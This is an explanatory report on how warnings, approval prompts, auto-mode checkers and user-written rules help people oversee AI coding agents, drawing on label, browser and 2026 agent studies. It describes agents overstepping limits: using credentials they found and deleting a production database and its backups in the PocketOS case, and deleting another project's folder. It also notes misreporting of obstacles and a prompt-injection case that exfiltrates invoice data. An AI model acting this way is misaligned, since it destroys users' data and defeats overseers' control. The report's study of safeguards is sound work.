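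Many products mix firm limits with written instructions, and users can easily mistake the instructions for firm limits. Wang and colleagues cite Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file, Cursor's rules files and the planning instructions of Devin, another coding agent. All three are only written instructions, and the researchers call relying on them "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Some of the same products have firmer controls, such as the policies that a Cursor administrator can set, but these generally require a configuration language or administrator rights. People without technical training are therefore left with written instructions, the weakest kind of limit.

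A vendor can also intend a limit to be firm but implement it incorrectly. The Cursor fault that Crane mentioned after the PocketOS deletion affected Plan Mode, which should have stopped the agent from making changes. Adversa AI describes a user who had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and lost about 70 files in December 2025. Customers would have needed to know about the fault before it was fixed.

Wang and colleagues wrote in the spring that no product relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That has become less true since auto mode was introduced. In Claude Code's default mode, a model now decides whether many shell commands are safe, although deny rules and a few compulsory prompts remain.

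### Settings named as warnings

Some vendors put the warning in the name of the setting. Claude Code users can turn off nearly all permission prompts by starting the program with "--dangerously-skip-permissions". Codex has a mode called "danger-full-access". These names have an advantage over documentation because users have to type or select them when they grant access.

The first time a user starts an interactive session with permission prompts disabled, Claude Code also shows a dialog asking them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without those checks. The program closes if the user declines; otherwise it stores the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions. Automated runs don't show the dialog at all. A single acceptance can therefore cover months of sessions, including work on projects that didn't exist when the user accepted.

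Even then, Claude Code prompts before it runs a command that it recognises as deleting a critical folder, and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Users can remove this prompt by setting the variable CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. The name signals more danger than the previous one but doesn't identify what is at risk. The text beside it in the November documentation is much better, because it covers both what the agent could destroy and how to limit the loss. Anthropic explains there that a command to delete the user's home directory can run without a prompt, and advises using the setting only in an isolated environment whose contents the user is willing to lose.

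### System cards

Laboratories use system cards to report how their models behave in tests. The cards are the natural place to describe failure modes, but they focus on other topics. Staufer and colleagues list the topics in the card for ChatGPT Agent: compliance with usage policies, attempts to defeat its safeguards, false statements, fairness, weapons, hacking and autonomy. The list does not include accidental destruction of a customer's data. They also warn that documents about a model alone may give buyers false assurance, since an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and settings.

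The card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains relevant findings. According to Anthropic's article on auto mode, the card documents a pattern of "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent pursues the user's goal by steps the user would not approve. The article's examples include using a credential the agent happened to find and deleting something that was in the way. The article separately describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one. Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database and, by Crane's account, did all of these things.

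Crane was a customer of Cursor and Railway. To learn of the pattern beforehand, he would ordinarily have had to read a technical report from Cursor's supplier and connect it with a token he had created on Railway's website for a purpose unrelated to the agent. The information was public, but it was published elsewhere than the two places where he made decisions about access.

Other findings in system cards could go unread for the same reason. Suppose the card for a model used in Codex reported that the model often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. This finding would be relevant to deletions even though it doesn't describe one, because a deployer who never hears of an obstacle has less reason to check what the agent did next. PocketOS's troubles began when an agent ran into an obstacle and looked for a way around it.

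A Codex user who never opened the card might well miss such a finding. When Michael and Roesner examined Codex in May and June 2026, its permission settings let users choose whether they or an AI reviewer approved actions in the current session. The researchers don't mention any of the model's test results appearing there. In the invented case, OpenAI could add a sentence beside that choice, such as "This model may not report problems it ran into, so check the files yourself."

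## When does a warning change what people do?

A warning beside a setting doesn't help a user who skips it, or who reads it and carries on anyway. Researchers have studied warnings for decades, mostly labels on products such as alcohol, cigarettes and chemicals, and later the warnings that web browsers show before a risky page. They have found that warnings can change what people do, sometimes by a lot, but that people never look at many of them.

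### From noticing to acting

Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, use the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model to break the problem into steps. A source sends a warning through a channel, such as a label or a screen. The person receiving it has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to act on it, and act. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, split noticing into two steps, because attention has to switch to the warning and then stay there long enough to take it in. If something blocks one step, the person never reaches the later ones.

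Suppose Railway had put this sentence on the page where PocketOS's founder, Crane, created his token: "This token can delete production volumes." It could have failed at any step:

- **Noticing:** Crane copies the token and closes the page without seeing the sentence.
- **Understanding:** He reads it but doesn't realise that deleting a volume also deletes the backups inside it.
- **Believing:** He thinks it doesn't apply to him, because he only wants the token for managing web domains.
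- **Motivation:** He accepts that there is a risk, but he needs the domains working that afternoon.
- **Acting:** He looks for a token that can manage domains without being able to delete volumes, and Railway doesn't offer one.

Better wording might have helped with the first four failures, but not the last. In *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter in a US Food and Drug Administration guide, Andrews (2011) makes the general point that warnings cannot compensate for flaws in a product's design.

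C-HIP works well as a checklist for finding out why a warning failed. It is a less complete account of how people decide, because people also obey warnings they have misunderstood, as many users of Google's Chrome browser did.

### How large is the effect?

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) is a meta-analysis that combines 243 results from 66 articles. It gives separate figures for several of the steps. It also distinguishes labels meant to get people to use a product less or stop using it from labels meant to get them to use it safely.

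| Outcome | Labels asking people to cut down or stop | Labels asking for safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The figures are correlations, where 0 means that the label made no difference. If half of a group saw a label and half of the whole group behaved safely, a correlation of 0.18 would mean that 59% of the people who saw the label behaved safely, compared with 41% of those who didn't. A correlation of 0.39 would mean about 70% compared with 30%.

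Labels that ask people to stop affect behaviour about half as much as they affect comprehension. C-HIP would predict this if some people drop out between understanding a label and acting on it. Safe-use labels, however, had a larger effect on behaviour than on anything else. This may be because different studies measured different steps, or because people will follow a simple instruction, such as to wear gloves, without taking in the reason for it.

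Vendors mostly use warnings about agents to get deployers to use the product safely, for example by choosing a narrower token or turning on a sandbox, and rarely to get them to give it up. The higher figure is therefore more relevant, though reorganising a company's permissions is much harder than putting on gloves.

Labels worked best, at 0.49, when a wider campaign had already introduced people to the message. The figure for how often people saw a label was only 0.12. A vendor might therefore gain more by covering the same danger in its setup guide, training material and the text beside the setting than by repeating one notice.

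Averages like these include many warnings that failed. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising*, report on an older meta-analysis by Cox and colleagues of 79 comparisons between a warning and no warning. Compliance was 15.7% higher on average with a warning, but in a third of the comparisons the warning had no effect or made behaviour less safe. Green and Armstrong are hostile to mandatory disclaimers and ran their own experiment for a court case about one. Andrews describes what appears to be the same meta-analysis more favourably, saying that warnings increased safe behaviour although a few studies found the opposite. Both descriptions can be right if most of the warnings that failed had no effect rather than making behaviour less safe.

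### Getting noticed

Many warnings fail because people don't look at them. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that this often happens with health warnings in alcohol and tobacco advertisements. These warnings were usually plain black-and-white text, and in one set of US advertisements they took up 3.2% of the space.

Wogalter and colleagues list the usual ways to make a warning noticeable, including large print, strong contrast, colour, borders and symbols. They also recommend placing the warning close to the hazard in space and time. In one experiment they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were working with. In another, people found information about the symptoms of toxic shock syndrome faster in a bulleted list than in a paragraph.

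Most people don't read information that a warning puts behind a link. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a study of browser warnings, found that Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of the security warnings that offered it. In the matching Firefox data, nobody clicked "Technical Details". Users of coding agents may be more curious, but if they behave at all similarly, most who see a short notice with a link to the documentation will read only the notice. Claude Code uses this kind of notice to announce its change of default mode.

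### Specific consequences

Wogalter and colleagues recommend four parts for a warning: a signal word such as "Danger" or "Caution", the hazard, the consequences, and what to do about it. Each part should be explicit. "Severe lung injury can result" is better than "You could be injured", and the instruction should name the type of protective equipment instead of telling people to protect themselves. In the experiments they cite, people who saw more explicit warnings thought the product was more dangerous, understood the hazard better and intended to be more careful. Most importantly, they were also more likely to use protective equipment, which is harder than intending to be careful.

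Railway could have applied the same pattern to its token page:

- **Signal word:** Warning
- **Hazard:** This token can delete any storage volume in your account.
- **Consequence:** Deleting a volume takes its data offline and deletes the backups stored with it.
- **Instruction:** For test work, create a token that is limited to the test project.

This is much more useful than "Keep your token safe", but it is also longer, and Andrews reports that people understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones. People also understand general advice, such as "read the label", less well than specific information, so a designer has to decide which specific facts are worth including.

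Unlike a printed label, software can fill in a warning's details. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which more people complied with a warning when it included their name. An agent's software could similarly insert the name of the database a command is about to delete, which would be shorter and more specific than a general description of databases.

Specific consequences can also be frightening, with mixed results. The review *Nature and Potential Impact of Alcohol Health Warning Labels* describes an experiment by Sillero-Rejon and colleagues that compared moderately and highly severe warnings. The highly severe ones made people more motivated to drink less, but also more inclined to avoid the warning and resist its message. Andrews, reviewing research on fear in persuasion, argues that designers often neglect whether people believe that the recommended action will work and that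 they can carry it out. The setting "--dangerously-skip-permissions" has this weakness because its name is alarming but doesn't include anything the user could do to be safer.

### Why people obey some browser warnings and ignore others

Browsers provide some of the best evidence of how people actually respond to warnings, because they can record the behaviour of millions of users. In the spring and early summer of 2013, Akhawe and Felt collected data on more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who shared their usage statistics.

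The study covered three kinds of browser warning. Malware warnings are for sites that spread harmful software, and phishing warnings are for sites that trick people into giving away passwords and other information. An SSL warning means the browser can't confirm that the connection is private and that the site is genuine. All three filled the page, and the user could leave or click through to the site. The table shows how often people clicked through.

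| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. Accuracy probably explains part of the difference between the rows. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, but an honest site with a badly configured server could set off an SSL warning. People who have ignored a few false alarms without harm have some reason to ignore the next warning.

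Accuracy doesn't explain why Chrome users ignored SSL warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users. To find out how much of the gap came from design, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, showed some Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning. They tested seven versions over ten days in August 2013 and recorded 130,754 warnings. Users clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's own warnings and 56.1% of the Firefox copies. The real Firefox warning also ended with a confirmation box, where about 15% of the remaining users turned back. The design effects therefore add up as follows:

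- warning page: 67.9 − 56.1 = about 12 percentage points
- confirmation box: 15% × 56.1 = about 8 points
- total: up to 20 of the 37 points between the two browsers

Some popular design ideas made little or no difference. Adding a picture of a policeman left the click-through rate at 68.9%, and restyling the Firefox copy to look like a Google product barely changed it. Requiring an extra click also had little effect, since 98% of users who clicked to reveal the button for proceeding then clicked that button.

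Akhawe and Felt had already suggested other explanations for the gap. Chrome came with a list of sensitive sites, including PayPal, whose SSL warnings users could not override. The warnings they could override were therefore more likely to involve unimportant sites, which could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked every time. If someone turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times, Chrome shows ten warnings and records a click-through rate of 90%. Firefox shows two and records 50% for the same behavior. If a vendor published how often its users approve an agent's actions, that figure would also depend partly on how often the software repeats a question.

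### Changing the choice without improving understanding

Google then redesigned Chrome's warning. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes the attempt to get people to understand the danger or, failing that, to turn back.

They rewrote the text to follow the usual advice. The old version discussed certificates and required the reading level of about a 16- or 17-year-old. The new one began "Your connection is not private", listed passwords, messages and credit cards as examples of what attackers might steal, and suited readers several years younger. To favour the safe choice, they made it a bright blue button and hid the link for proceeding until the user clicked "Advanced". In the summer of 2014, they tested the text and the design on users of pre-release versions of Chrome.

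| Text | Design | Users turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone added 1.2 points, and the new design added another 26. The yellow version did worse than the grey one, although colour generally helped in the experiments on product labels. Brighter colour may add little to a warning that already fills the screen. After Google released the grey version to the public, the share of warnings at which users turned back rose from 37% to 62%.

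Understanding improved much less. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. With the new text, 49.2% chose the right one, up from 37.7% with the old text. Random guessing would have scored 50%. They also asked what a hacker might be able to see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either Chrome text, only 18% chose bank statements, and most thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

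The result is encouraging for a vendor that knows which choice is safer for nearly everyone. People usually lose little by leaving a suspicious website, so Google could steer them away without teaching them about encryption. A vendor could likewise make an agent's sandbox the easy choice and require some effort to turn it off.

But the vendor can't highlight the right button when the decision depends on facts that only the deployer has, such as whether a folder holds the only copy of a year's work. A deployer deciding whether a token should be able to delete a database needs to understand what the token can do, and the Chrome redesign is poor evidence that a short warning can give them that understanding. Google could not tell which of its warnings concerned real attacks, and some of the people who turned back were avoiding harmless sites.

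### The cost of complying

In Chrome, the safe choice took one click and the risky one took more. Felt and colleagues estimated the benefit of such hurdles at 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated the extra steps are. The effort deters some people, others may take a hidden option as a sign that the browser doesn't recommend it, and everyone has to look at the warning a little longer. Felt and colleagues also cite experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which small hurdles improved people's decisions about installing software. But in earlier laboratory work by Sunshine and colleagues, some participants found Firefox's warning so hard to get past that they asked to switch browsers.

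Surprisingly, people complied more with warnings when complying cost them more, according to Andrews's summary of a meta-analysis of more than 44 studies. People may take a costly precaution as a sign of serious danger, but Andrews gives no explanation and no figure. One line in a summary is too little evidence to justify making safe settings harder to use, especially since a deployer can usually avoid the extra effort by ignoring the warning.

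### What happens when warnings repeat

Wogalter and colleagues report that the more often people encounter a warning, the less likely they are to notice it, which psychologists call habituation. Familiarity with a product has a similar effect, because people who have used it many times without harm see it as less dangerous.

Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users dismissed SSL warnings about common errors more often and more quickly than warnings about rarer ones.

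| Error | Share of SSL warnings | Clicked through | Time within which about half of click-throughs came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown certificate issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, and they may well be right. But they compared different errors and did not track how the same people responded as they saw more warnings. The most common error may also have appeared more often on sites that users had good reason to trust. Akhawe and Felt doubt this because the type of error made little difference in Firefox. However, their Firefox figures include only people who had already clicked twice towards the site, most of whom had presumably decided to continue.

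Users still turned back at 61% of the redesigned Chrome warnings about four months after release, which suggests that the redesign's success was not just due to novelty. But most of those users saw no more than one SSL warning a month. A coding agent that asks permission for every command can easily produce more prompts in an hour than they saw in a year. The Chrome result therefore supports rare warnings about serious dangers, but it is little evidence that people will heed an agent that asks constantly.

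It is less clear how long a break from warnings must last before people pay attention to them again. None of the three browser studies followed people through a period without warnings, so vendors can't learn from them whether an afternoon is enough or whether it takes a month.

Changing a warning's appearance or content may slow habituation. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment with alcohol labels in which people who saw several warnings in rotation learned more about the hazards than people who saw one design. The experiment measured knowledge, so it doesn't show whether anybody drank less. A familiar warning may still be of some use, since a glance at it can remind people of a danger they already know about.

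The other remedy is to show fewer warnings. Akhawe and Felt recommend that before adding a warning, designers work out how often it will appear. For an agent, that would mean counting the approval prompts an ordinary day's work produces, then using sandboxes and narrow permissions to remove the ones that don't need a person's judgment.

### Do the experiments reflect real life?

Much of the research on labels is open to the objection that people are on their best behaviour in a laboratory or a survey. *Sugary drink warnings*, a meta-analysis, covers 26 studies, of which 69% showed the warnings in a computer survey and none took place in a real shop or restaurant. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes another meta-analysis, with 22,549 participants, whose main results concern what people intended to do. Wogalter and colleagues acknowledge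 that researchers have tested very few warnings in actual use, partly because measuring compliance can be expensive and risky.

Real-world evidence on alcohol labels looks weaker than the laboratory results. According to *Alcohol Counter-Advertising and the Media*, a study of adolescents found no improvement in drinking, or in driving after drinking, attributable to the labels. Pregnant light drinkers did drink less after the labels appeared, though Andrews calls the change small. Some researchers blame a ceiling effect, in which a label can't teach people anything because they already know the risk. An agent's reach is different, since Crane did not know what his token could delete.

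Laboratory studies of browser warnings erred in the other direction, by overstating how often people click through. Sunshine and colleagues found that 55% to 60% of participants clicked through a slightly older version of Firefox's SSL warning, and Sotirakopoulos and colleagues found that 80% did. Akhawe and Felt measured a rate of 33% in ordinary browsing. Changes to the warning may explain some of the difference, but more than 40% of the participants in Sotirakopoulos's study said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Schechter and colleagues saw a related effect when they showed a warning to 57 people logging into a bank's website. Overall, 53% clicked through, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords did.

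So an artificial experiment can make a warning look more or less effective than it is. Asking people what they intend to do probably makes it look more effective, because stating a good intention takes no effort. Giving them a task with nothing of their own at stake makes it look less effective. Both problems apply to tests of warnings about agents, where participants may be working on the researcher's disposable files.

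Timing may also help explain why browser warnings and bottle labels differ in effect. A browser warning interrupts people as they make a decision and offers them an immediate way out, while a bottle label is meant to make people resist a habit later. A message beside the button that creates a token is closer to a browser warning, whereas a notice in a contract or an annual security briefing is closer to a bottle label.

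### Who ignores warnings, and when they backfire

Technical knowledge doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Akhawe and Felt found that Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, while those on Windows clicked through 8.9%. Linux doesn't protect anyone from typing a password into a fake site, though its users might reasonably worry less about malware, much of which is written for Windows. For Chrome's malware warning, however, Linux users were the more cautious group. Still, many users of coding agents are programmers, so a vendor that tested its warnings only on the general public could overestimate how well they work.

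Some warnings increase the behavior they are meant to prevent. Green and Armstrong cite an experiment in a US national park where visitors were stealing pieces of petrified wood. When a sign drew attention to how common the thefts were, 7.9% of the pieces disappeared, compared with just under 3% when there was no sign. The sign seems to have persuaded visitors that taking wood was normal. A vendor that wrote "Many users turn off approval prompts, but we advise against it" would risk the same effect.

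*Warning* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, argues that even a warning with new and important information can backfire. Its model starts from three observations: a warning can draw attention to the behaviour it discourages, that behaviour is often rewarding (as texting while driving is), and people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare events.

Switching off an agent's approval prompts fits all three. A warning about the setting also advertises it to users who didn't know it existed. The setting saves time in nearly every session, and most users will go months without a serious loss, so the warning looks more exaggerated with each uneventful session.

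## Do approval prompts help people stop a harmful agent action?

An approval prompt avoids some weaknesses of other warnings, because it appears just before the agent acts and refusing takes one click. But people who use a coding agent may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all about harmless commands. In several 2026 experiments, people shown ordinary prompts often approved the request they should have refused. More informative prompts help, but they take longer to read.

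### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the largest experiment. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and answer permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's checker, a second AI model that reviews actions in place of the user.

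| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the checker stopped 89%. Having the testers review what the checker allowed would have added little, since they refused only six of those 116 commands. Someone who saw only the checker's doubtful cases might do better, because they would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully.

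People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Research on habituation would predict this decline. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

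Habituation within a session also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. If a vendor reduced the number of prompts but didn't otherwise change them, the share of people who stop the command might return to 17%, which is still very low.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and approving a destructive command in a disposable test environment can even be sensible. Real users would probably be somewhat more careful, just as people who logged into a bank with their own passwords were more likely to heed a warning. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual.

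The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't tell how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused or the checker blocked in the same sessions. This matters because a tester who refused everything would have had a perfect score. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic put the checker's false alarms at 0.4% of ordinary actions, which suggests that its high score doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

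Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. The company says customers on its business plans who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). In interviews at a conference the month before, Anthropic staff told Willison, an independent programmer, that almost everyone at the company used auto mode and that they would soon publish evaluations showing much lower risks than with an average human reviewer. They may already have had the results by then.

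None of this is likely to reverse the result. People with their own files at stake would match the checker only if they refused dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. The study is good evidence that ordinary prompts are a weak safeguard, but it is less reliable as a measure of how weak they are in real work.

### What happens in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for safe commands, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts.

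The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently read some of what the agent shows them, though people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. A plan also covers many actions at once and arrives when the user expects to make a decision. Anthropic doesn't report which of these differences matters, but the contrast suggests a vendor could put important information about reach in the plan rather than in the prompts that follow.

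Many users have stopped seeing most prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. About half of command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, and an agent that can run any Python code without asking can delete almost anything the user can.

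Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged for review by its safety system and came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

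These figures are weaker evidence than the tester study. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The percentages also leave out sessions that the system didn't flag, and this could change the result. Suppose it flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions but 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions:

- manual approval: 10 × 6.3% = 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000
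- auto mode: 30 × 2.4% = 0.72 per 1,000

In this invented case, auto mode would be slightly worse. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the number of sessions in each mode and the share it flagged.

### The change of default

Anthropic published these results on 7 August. A week later it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had pinned a different default. In October the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans, which brings the change to many people who don't write code.

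Users still see some approval prompts. When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

The evidence supports the change for users who were clicking through prompts. It is less convincing for people who review carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that they check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense despite the 13.6% success rate if the person examines a few important changes properly instead of answering hundreds of routine prompts, but the tester study didn't measure that kind of review.

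The 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. In May, *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) replayed 50 real sessions from six developers through the version of auto mode then available. The sessions contained 1,435 tool calls, and the researchers had marked 291 of them as going beyond what the user had authorised, for example by writing to a different project's folder. Auto mode stopped six of the 291. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed this as an ordinary operation on local files.

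Li and colleagues don't regard this as a defect. The checker judged whether an action looked risky in itself and kept no record of the limits implied by the user's earlier approvals. Their definition was also broad, covering a fifth of all the calls, most of them probably harmless. They were also promoting their own system, which caught 278. Still, a deployer would want to hear about a deletion in an unrelated project. A vendor that advertises the 89% figure should explain that it doesn't cover actions that look routine but affect the wrong files.

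### More information in the prompt

People can't refuse a harmful action if nothing in the prompt suggests harm. In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some of these commands were long and hard to read, while others were short and looked routine, such as "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code the script contains.

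In November, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when an approval prompt gives them more information (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to fill a file named report.csv with the complete invoice data instead. It then requests approval to send the auditor that file. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

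Eighty volunteers reviewed requests like this one, with 20 using each of four prompt designs. Each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half the requests were legitimate and half broke the user's instructions.

| Design | What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | The next action in a few words | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
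| Exact details | Adds the tool's actual inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Adds the user's instructions and every earlier step, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | The same facts as the log, arranged around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The extra information in the full log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the short description. Hossain and colleagues give no confidence interval for this difference, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each person's six decisions on unsafe requests carried only as much information as three independent ones.

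The full log and the consequence summary contain the same facts, so comparing them shows how much better organisation helps. The summary quotes the user's restriction, lists the exact action, and connects the two in a statement beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". It highlights the steps that support this statement, which the reviewer can open. It does not state whether the action breaks the rules.

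People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the summary and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the summary reduced approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The summary may have helped a good deal or not at all. People decided about five seconds faster with the summary than with the log.

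### What better prompts cost

Reviewers took at least twice as long with the log or the summary as with the short description, and found both much more demanding. They also refused more legitimate requests. With the short description they refused 10 of 120, and with the summary they refused 17.

These costs would matter more in ordinary work, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose a company's developers see 10,000 prompts, ten of them harmful, and behave as the volunteers did:

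- short description: 4.5 of the 10 harmful actions stopped, about 830 legitimate ones refused
- consequence summary: 7.6 of the 10 stopped, about 1,415 legitimate ones refused
- extra reading time with the summary: about 17 seconds × 10,000 = 47 hours

Stopping three more harmful actions could easily justify 47 hours if one of them would have deleted a production database, but not if all ten were changes that Git could reverse. A vendor would do better to reserve the detailed prompt for actions that could cause serious loss and automate decisions about the rest.

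The volunteers would probably behave differently if so few requests were harmful. Even with the short description, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. But their only task was reviewing requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. They didn't register their analysis in advance, and their scenarios involved email, shared documents and purchasing, so the study doesn't directly measure how people respond to destructive commands.

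The summary did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. A one-sentence summary may be too short to explain such a chain.

In the PocketOS case, a prompt with this design would have shown where the token came from and what the volume held: "This token comes from a file unrelated to your task. The volume holds production data, and deleting it deletes its backups." Cursor's software could have recorded where the agent found the token. Only Railway could have supplied the details about the volume, so a prompt like this would need the cloud provider's cooperation.

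Hossain and colleagues also used their record of the agent's steps to block actions without asking anyone. They tested this with two small models as agents. Harmful runs in which a forbidden action went through fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The scenarios were different from the ones that people reviewed, and the software had a complete record to work from. Even so, where a rule is clear enough for software to apply, blocking the action looks much more dependable than asking a person to approve it.

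### Alerts that interrupt

Another experiment, *Are You Sure?* (2026), tested warnings that were more or less intrusive. In it, 303 people carried out tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or booking a trip, with agents that an attacker had manipulated. Some saw one disclaimer at the start. Others saw a small reminder beside every response, or an alert that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped their work until they acknowledged the alert.

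Of the people given the disclaimer, 8.6% noticed anything wrong, compared with 20.0% of those given the reminder and 25.0% of those given the alert. The paper reports conflicting sizes for the three groups, so these percentages are somewhat uncertain. The order is plausible, but three-quarters of the people interrupted by an alert still missed the problem.

The alert helped most when people could easily check the output. In a web search task, 50% of people noticed with the alert, compared with 9.8% with the disclaimer. In an email task, the difference was smaller, at 15% compared with 9.3%. An interruption gives people a reason to check the output but doesn't make the evidence easier to understand.

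Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. Displays of an agent's past steps have a similar problem. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a better display helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

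### Rules that users write in advance

If people answer prompts badly, they might do better by setting rules beforehand, when they have time to think. Yan studied this in August with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, actions nobody had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

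One group approved or refused every action. For another, an AI model had already decided which actions needed the person's approval. The last group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Approved the permanent deletion when asked |
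|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 35% |
| AI model decided when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 36% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 59% |

After adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, though this difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing the rules didn't clearly save time either.

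Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so most rules left the decision to the user when the action came up. The "ask" rules sent 199 of this group's 245 overreach actions back to the user as ordinary prompts, and people approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 overreach actions went ahead in total.

This explains why the rules added so little protection, but not why people who had written rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action. Cautious people may account for part of the gap, because they chose "never" and so didn't see those prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because even counting everything their rules blocked, people who wrote rules let through 60% of all overreach. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they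 had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't show whether it did.

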